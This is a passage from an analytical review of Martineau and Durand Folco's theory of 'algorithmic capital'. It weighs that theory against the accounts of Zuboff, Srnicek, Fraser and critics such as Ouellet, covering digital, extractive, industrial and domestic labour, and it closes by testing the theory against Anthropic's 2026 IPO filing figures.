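Platforms might also earn money by helping other companies sell. Alessandra Mularoni and Nick Dyer-Witheford, who build on Srnicek, take this view in a 2025 book. As Sansom (2026) explains in *Cole Sansom reviews Cybernetic Circulation Complex*, they trace the dominance of Google and Meta to circulation, the stage at which companies sell what they have made. Targeted advertising and fast delivery speed up sales, which increases the revenue from goods that others have produced. The shoe company therefore has a good reason to pay Facebook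 its $20, even if users aren't workers. Sansom objects that the book sometimes blurs the difference between Meta and a company like Apple, which has large product lines of its own.

The answer also matters for the disagreement with Zuboff. If users aren't working, she is right to describe them as dispossessed. The complaint that she leaves out workers would still hold for warehouse staff and content moderators. Srnicek does discuss both groups, and Martineau and Durand Folco cite him on the moderators. They could therefore drop the claim that users do unpaid work and keep most of what they say about labour.

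## The case for algorithmic capital as the broader concept

Martineau and Durand Folco distinguish algorithmic capital from algorithmic capitalism. Algorithmic capital is a logic of accumulation, a social relation and a form of power, while algorithmic capitalism is the whole society in which it predominates. For example, a public hospital that uses software to plan its nurses' shifts is part of algorithmic capitalism even though it isn't accumulating capital.

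Martineau and Durand Folco don't keep to this distinction everywhere. In *Les quatre moments du travail*, they call algorithmic capital itself a regime of accumulation, whereas in *The AI Fix?* the regime is algorithmic capitalism. The definition has also become broader. Their English summary of the book describes algorithmic capital as an extractive industry too, and Verso's description of the English edition adds "a relation to nature". Such a broad term is easy for others to use loosely. In a talk on Canal-U (2025), a French academic video site, the speaker credits the two with "capital algorithmique" but uses it simply to mean the services of large technology companies, from Tinder to Nvidia.

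### What algorithms do

Martineau and Durand Folco's most distinctive claim is that the algorithm is the "structuring principle" of the new regime. They support it by listing the roles algorithms play, seven in the French article and eight in *The AI Fix?*.

Two of the roles concern work. Algorithms assign tasks, as when TaskRabbit finds someone to move a customer's furniture, and they increasingly determine how people do their work. Another two concern business. Companies compete over algorithms and the data that feed them. Algorithms also bring in money, either by helping to produce goods and services or through differential rent, the extra income from controlling a better resource than competitors have. The owner of an unusually good algorithm can collect this rent, much as the owner of unusually fertile land can.

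In daily life, algorithms come between people and their friends, their sources of information and their own time. Durand Folco and Martineau argue that algorithms speed up work, degrade leisure and tie the household's time more closely to the market. On information, Durand Folco told Berthier about a Canadian law meant to give news organisations some of the platforms' revenue. Meta responded by blocking news on its networks, and people began sharing screenshots. But blocking news was a business decision by the networks' owner, and Srnicek's theory of platforms explains Meta's power to make that decision at least as well as the concept of algorithmic capital does.

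The remaining role is outside private companies, in organisations such as armies, hospitals and charities. Martineau's example is police software that uses past arrests to forecast where crimes will happen. Officers patrol those places more, so they find more crime there and make more arrests, which seem to confirm the forecast. This affects Black people most in the United States and Indigenous people most in Canada, because the police have long arrested them at higher rates.

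The list shows that algorithms are widespread, but a technology can be widespread without being the core of the economy. Martineau and Durand Folco compare algorithms to electricity and railways, which became necessary to almost all production. Someone could have drawn up a similar list for electricity in 1950, when it ran factories, telephones, hospitals and kitchens, and electric light had changed when people worked and slept. Yet the postwar economy is usually called Fordism, after a way of organising production and wages.

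Algorithms do have a better claim than electricity in some of these roles. Uber's software matches drivers with passengers and sets the fare, and the company would have no business without it. A mining company that uses algorithms to decide when to service its trucks lowers its costs, but its business stays much the same. To show that algorithms are the core, Martineau and Durand Folco would need evidence that the economy now depends more on companies like Uber than on companies like the miner, and neither article measures this. Their wording is also inconsistent. In the French article, the algorithm is the "objet principal" of competition between firms, but in *The AI Fix?* algorithms and data are only "a central object" of it.

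### Households, nature and public power

Algorithmic capital gets most of its breadth from Fraser's view that the economy depends on households, nature and public power. Households mainly supply social reproduction, the work of raising, feeding and caring for people, which women mostly do. Capitalism tends to weaken all three, so its crises can begin in nature or households as well as in finance.

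Martineau and Durand Folco add technology to the conditions that capitalism depends on. They argue that no form of capitalism, even an agrarian one, could have worked without tools, transport and communication. They also add a stage to Fraser's history of capitalism, which ends with neoliberal, financial capitalism.

This wider frame helps to explain why people buy some of the technology. Companies offer algorithms as remedies for the damage in each sphere, such as efficient farming for the climate, smart cities for poor government and robots for the shortage of carers. Japan, which has the world's oldest population, pioneered care robots. Research by James Wright, which Martineau and Durand Folco cite, found the results disappointing. The robots were very expensive and needed looking after, and some elderly patients wouldn't do what a robot asked unless a human was there too. A care home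 would want such a machine because the population is ageing and carers are scarce, and we couldn't learn that by looking only at surveillance or platforms.

Ouellet objects that this holistic approach turns algorithmic capital into a system that oppresses fixed groups of victims, and overlooks how people's particular practices shape the whole. His objection applies less to the labour article than he suggests, because there Martineau and Durand Folco follow the historian E. P. Thompson, for whom a class comes into being when people struggle together. They describe Uber drivers trying to form unions, and people who do small online tasks organising to rate their clients.

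### Four kinds of labour

Martineau and Durand Folco use "algorithmic labour" to cover digital, extractive, industrial and domestic labour. Digital labour includes driving for Uber and posting on social networks, as well as the work of well-paid engineers at the platforms' headquarters and of people who label data to train AI. IBM used a platform with 200,000 such workers to train its Watson system. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where companies post small tasks for anyone to take, the median income was less than $2 an hour, according to a 2019 account.

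Their main case of extractive labour is the mining of coltan, an ore that yields the tantalum used in nearly all digital devices. More than 80 per cent of the world's coltan lies in an area that straddles Rwanda and the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. Some miners work for themselves, while others work at gunpoint for militias or the Congolese army. Unlike many miners, dealers know the prices and can tell coltan from cheaper ores that look like it.

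The main case for industrial labour is Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones and many other devices. Its largest complex, in Shenzhen, employs more than 430,000 people, many of whom live in crowded company dormitories and regularly work 72 hours a week. After eighteen young workers threw themselves from the dormitory windows in 2010, Foxconn barred the windows and put up nets.

Domestic labour is the paid or unpaid work of running a home. Martineau and Durand Folco include it in their account partly because apps now assign much of the paid work, such as babysitting and cooking.

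This usefully corrects any theory in which data seems to come from nowhere. But the category is so wide that it hardly distinguishes the present from the recent past. Electronics makers needed tantalum before 2007, and a Foxconn worker assembles a games console the same way whatever software it will run. Martineau and Durand Folco are more convincing when they describe changes in what factories make and how. Manufacturers now fit beds and cars with sensors that keep supplying data after the sale, and use industrial platforms to automate their own production.

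Martineau and Durand Folco also argue that users who see an algorithm recommend a book or drive a car attribute this power to the machine itself, when it depends on all this hidden work. They call this illusion the fetishism of the algorithm. Their choice of name fits slightly poorly with this argument, since "algorithmic capital" also emphasizes the machine. They could answer that by "algorithm" they mean a relation between people, but a name that mentioned the people would have been clearer.

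### One refrigerator, three theories

The Samsung refrigerator in *The AI Fix?* makes it easier to see what each theory explains. Martineau and Durand Folco describe the appliance in detail but don't apply each of the three theories to it, so the comparison that follows is this report's own, based on their material.

Zuboff's theory explains the refrigerator's sensors. The refrigerator needs pictures from the camera inside its door so that the owner can check from the shop whether there is milk, but it doesn't need data about the family's conversations, mealtimes or taste in music. Such data would be behavioural surplus, which Samsung could use to predict what the family will buy. Martineau and Durand Folco call this data a gold mine for Samsung, but they don't report what the company earns from it.

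Srnicek's theory explains the screen on the door of Samsung's smart fridge. The screen can run Netflix, Uber, an app for supermarket deals and another that pays for the groceries. Samsung therefore stands between the household and the companies that want to reach it, and can influence which of them do. Amazon has a stronger position with Alexa. Because Alexa buys mostly from Amazon, sellers have to compete for a good place in Amazon's system, and Amazon can charge them for it. Amazon would have this power even if it recorded very little of what people said at home.

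The third theory also accounts for the labor involved. Someone probably mined tantalum for the refrigerator's electronics, and someone assembled them. Someone in the household has to set up the apps and keep them working. If the family orders food through the refrigerator, other people pack and deliver it. People paid a few cents a task can also transcribe or label recordings of the family's speech to help train language models.

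Of these additions, the housework and the model training support the argument best. We learn little about algorithms from the labour of mining and assembling parts, because a refrigerator with a digital thermometer and no internet connection requires it too. Martineau and Durand Folco recall Betty Friedan's observation that housework expanded to fill the time available after washing machines arrived, and they expect smart appliances to follow the same pattern. They also concede that an assistant might lighten some of the load, though its users would give up some privacy. They raise a question about housework that Zuboff and Srnicek don't, but they haven't answered it yet, since they mostly imagine these cases and don't measure how much time people spend on them.

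### What the new name adds

Martineau and Durand Folco complain that the many names for the digital economy cause confusion, and Ouellet replies that theirs adds to it. He thinks they are repeating a mistake that commentators have made since the late 1990s, of announcing that first knowledge, then data and now algorithms have created a new logic of accumulation. He also points out that algorithms go back to the ninth century, but this is irrelevant because Martineau and Durand Folco are dating a way of doing business. His comparison with the 1990s is a stronger objection, although the mistakes of earlier commentators don't prove that Martineau and Durand Folco are wrong.

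A similar dispute broke out in France in 2025 over "techno-feudalism", the economist Cédric Durand's name for the digital economy. Durand replies to two critics, Evgeny Morozov and Frédéric Lordon, in *Où le numérique nous emmène-t-il ?*. Lordon worried that a new name for the latest form of capitalism would distract people from the need to break with capitalism itself. This objection applies less to Martineau and Durand Folco, because they reject techno-feudalism and want to leave capitalism altogether.

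Mircea Vultur, a professor at Quebec's Institut national de la recherche scientifique, viewed the concept much more favorably. In his review, *Jonathan Durand Folco et Jonathan Martineau, Le capital algorithmique* (2023), he writes that Durand Folco and Martineau define their terms carefully and praises their documentation.

Vultur objects mainly to the book's politics. He considers some of its theses contestable speculation, especially the idea that algorithmic capital serves an American "postcolonial imperialism", and he finds the pages on this exasperating. The book also proposes to nationalise the telecommunications companies Vidéotron and Bell in Quebec and to use AI for economic planning. Vultur would rather trust the market's spontaneous adjustments, though he gives no evidence that these will deal with the problems the book describes. Still, one can evidently find the concept of algorithmic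 capital useful and reject the book's socialism.

### A new regime or more finance?

The new regime of accumulation is the hardest part of the theory to establish. Martineau and Durand Folco take the concept of such a regime from the French regulation school, whose economists hold that suitable institutions can help capitalism overcome its contradictions for a time. A regime also needs a mode of regulation, the rules and habits that keep people's behaviour compatible with it. They argue that under algorithmic capitalism this mode is "algorithmic governmentality", which steers people through recommendations, scores and automated decisions. In the Berthier interview, Martineau gives the example of a car insurer that uses sensors to reward careful drivers with lower premiums.

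Martineau and Durand Folco say that algorithmic governmentality coordinates many separate decisions, but in *The AI Fix?* they don't explain how this keeps growth going. Under Fordism, union wages helped create demand for what factories made, but cheaper insurance for careful drivers has no comparable effect on the economy.

Ouellet argues that the old financial regime never ended. Since the early twentieth century, he writes, large corporations have increasingly drawn their value from intangible assets, such as patents and brands, which give their owners a claim on future income. He cites an estimate that such assets make up 95 per cent of the value of Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. Changes in American law helped by allowing universities and companies to patent the results of publicly funded research, and by letting pension funds invest in firms with many intangible assets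 and no revenue. Ouellet sees personal data as a newer asset of the same kind.

Ouellet cites Montalban, Frigant and Jullien (2019), *Platform economy as a new form of capitalism*, in support. In the passage he quotes, these regulation economists conclude that the rise of platforms is a change within the financialised regime, depends on that regime's money and finance, and speeds up its existing trends. In an earlier version of the paper, Frigant, Jullien and Montalban (2017) also doubted that platforms could produce stable long-term growth. Ouellet goes too far in saying that such work refutes Martineau and Durand Folco, because it concerns platforms such as Uber and came out before their book and the boom in generative AI. But it puts the burden of proof on them, since they use the regulation school's definition of a regime.

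Martineau and Durand Folco accept part of this. They write that the crisis of 2007–08 did not end financialisation, and they treat the following decade as a transition with both "ruptures and continuities". They still think the new stage supersedes the neoliberal one, and in the interview Martineau cites technology companies' lead over oil companies and banks in profitability and stock-market value. The profits support his case, but stock-market value is weaker evidence that an algorithmic logic has replaced a financial one, because it measures what investors expect to earn.

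The two sides disagree less about the history than their language suggests. Ouellet also divides the digital economy at the 2008 crisis, and says it centred on intellectual property before then and on data afterwards. He calls the later period a new phase of financialised capitalism, while Martineau and Durand Folco call it a new regime. To choose between them, we would need to know whether companies can now keep growing on what they earn from algorithms or still depend on investors' hopes.

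### An AI company's accounts

Most of the growth of companies that sell access to AI models came after both the book and Ouellet's review. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to go public in October 2026, and its figures allow a rough test. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's revenue in the first half of the year was $16.28 billion, up 1,300 per cent on a year earlier. About 80 per cent of this came from businesses that pay for the models by usage, for tasks such as coding and accounting, and a much smaller share came from individual subscriptions.

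"Surveillance" describes Anthropic's business poorly because its customers pay for the service they use, whereas Zuboff's surveillance capitalists give the service away and sell predictions about its users. From the advertisers' side, MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* likewise reports that the company is building a software ecosystem, not an advertising network. An AI company with more consumers among its users might still turn to advertising, so the point doesn't hold for the whole industry.

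"Algorithmic" fits Anthropic better, because the company sells a trained model. In the same six months it spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers. We would expect that if companies now compete over algorithms. But Martineau and Durand Folco also describe the new logic as "data extraction and behavior prediction". That description, which they take largely from Zuboff, is a poor fit for a company that charges other businesses for help with coding.

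Srnicek's theory explains who owns the machines. Anthropic rents most of its computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, and has promised them and smaller suppliers at least $475 billion in future payments. Kahn puts the total at up to $750 billion when chip leases are included. Anthropic owes much of this money even if its customers barely use its models, and many customers can leave with little or no notice.

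Such contracts make sense only if revenue keeps growing very fast, which supports Ouellet's view that technology companies depend on expected future income. The scale of the investment also supports this view. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) counts $141 billion raised by Anthropic. But he also finds that it still had $131 billion of this on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Ouellet described the excitement about generative AI as a story the financial community tells to justify its investments, but the sales are now too large for that to be the whole explanation.

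The sales don't show that a new regime exists either. At its revenue pace in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would need more than fourteen years of revenue to pay even the $475 billion. Martineau and Durand Folco will have a much stronger case if customers' spending grows enough to cover such contracts after investors become cautious.
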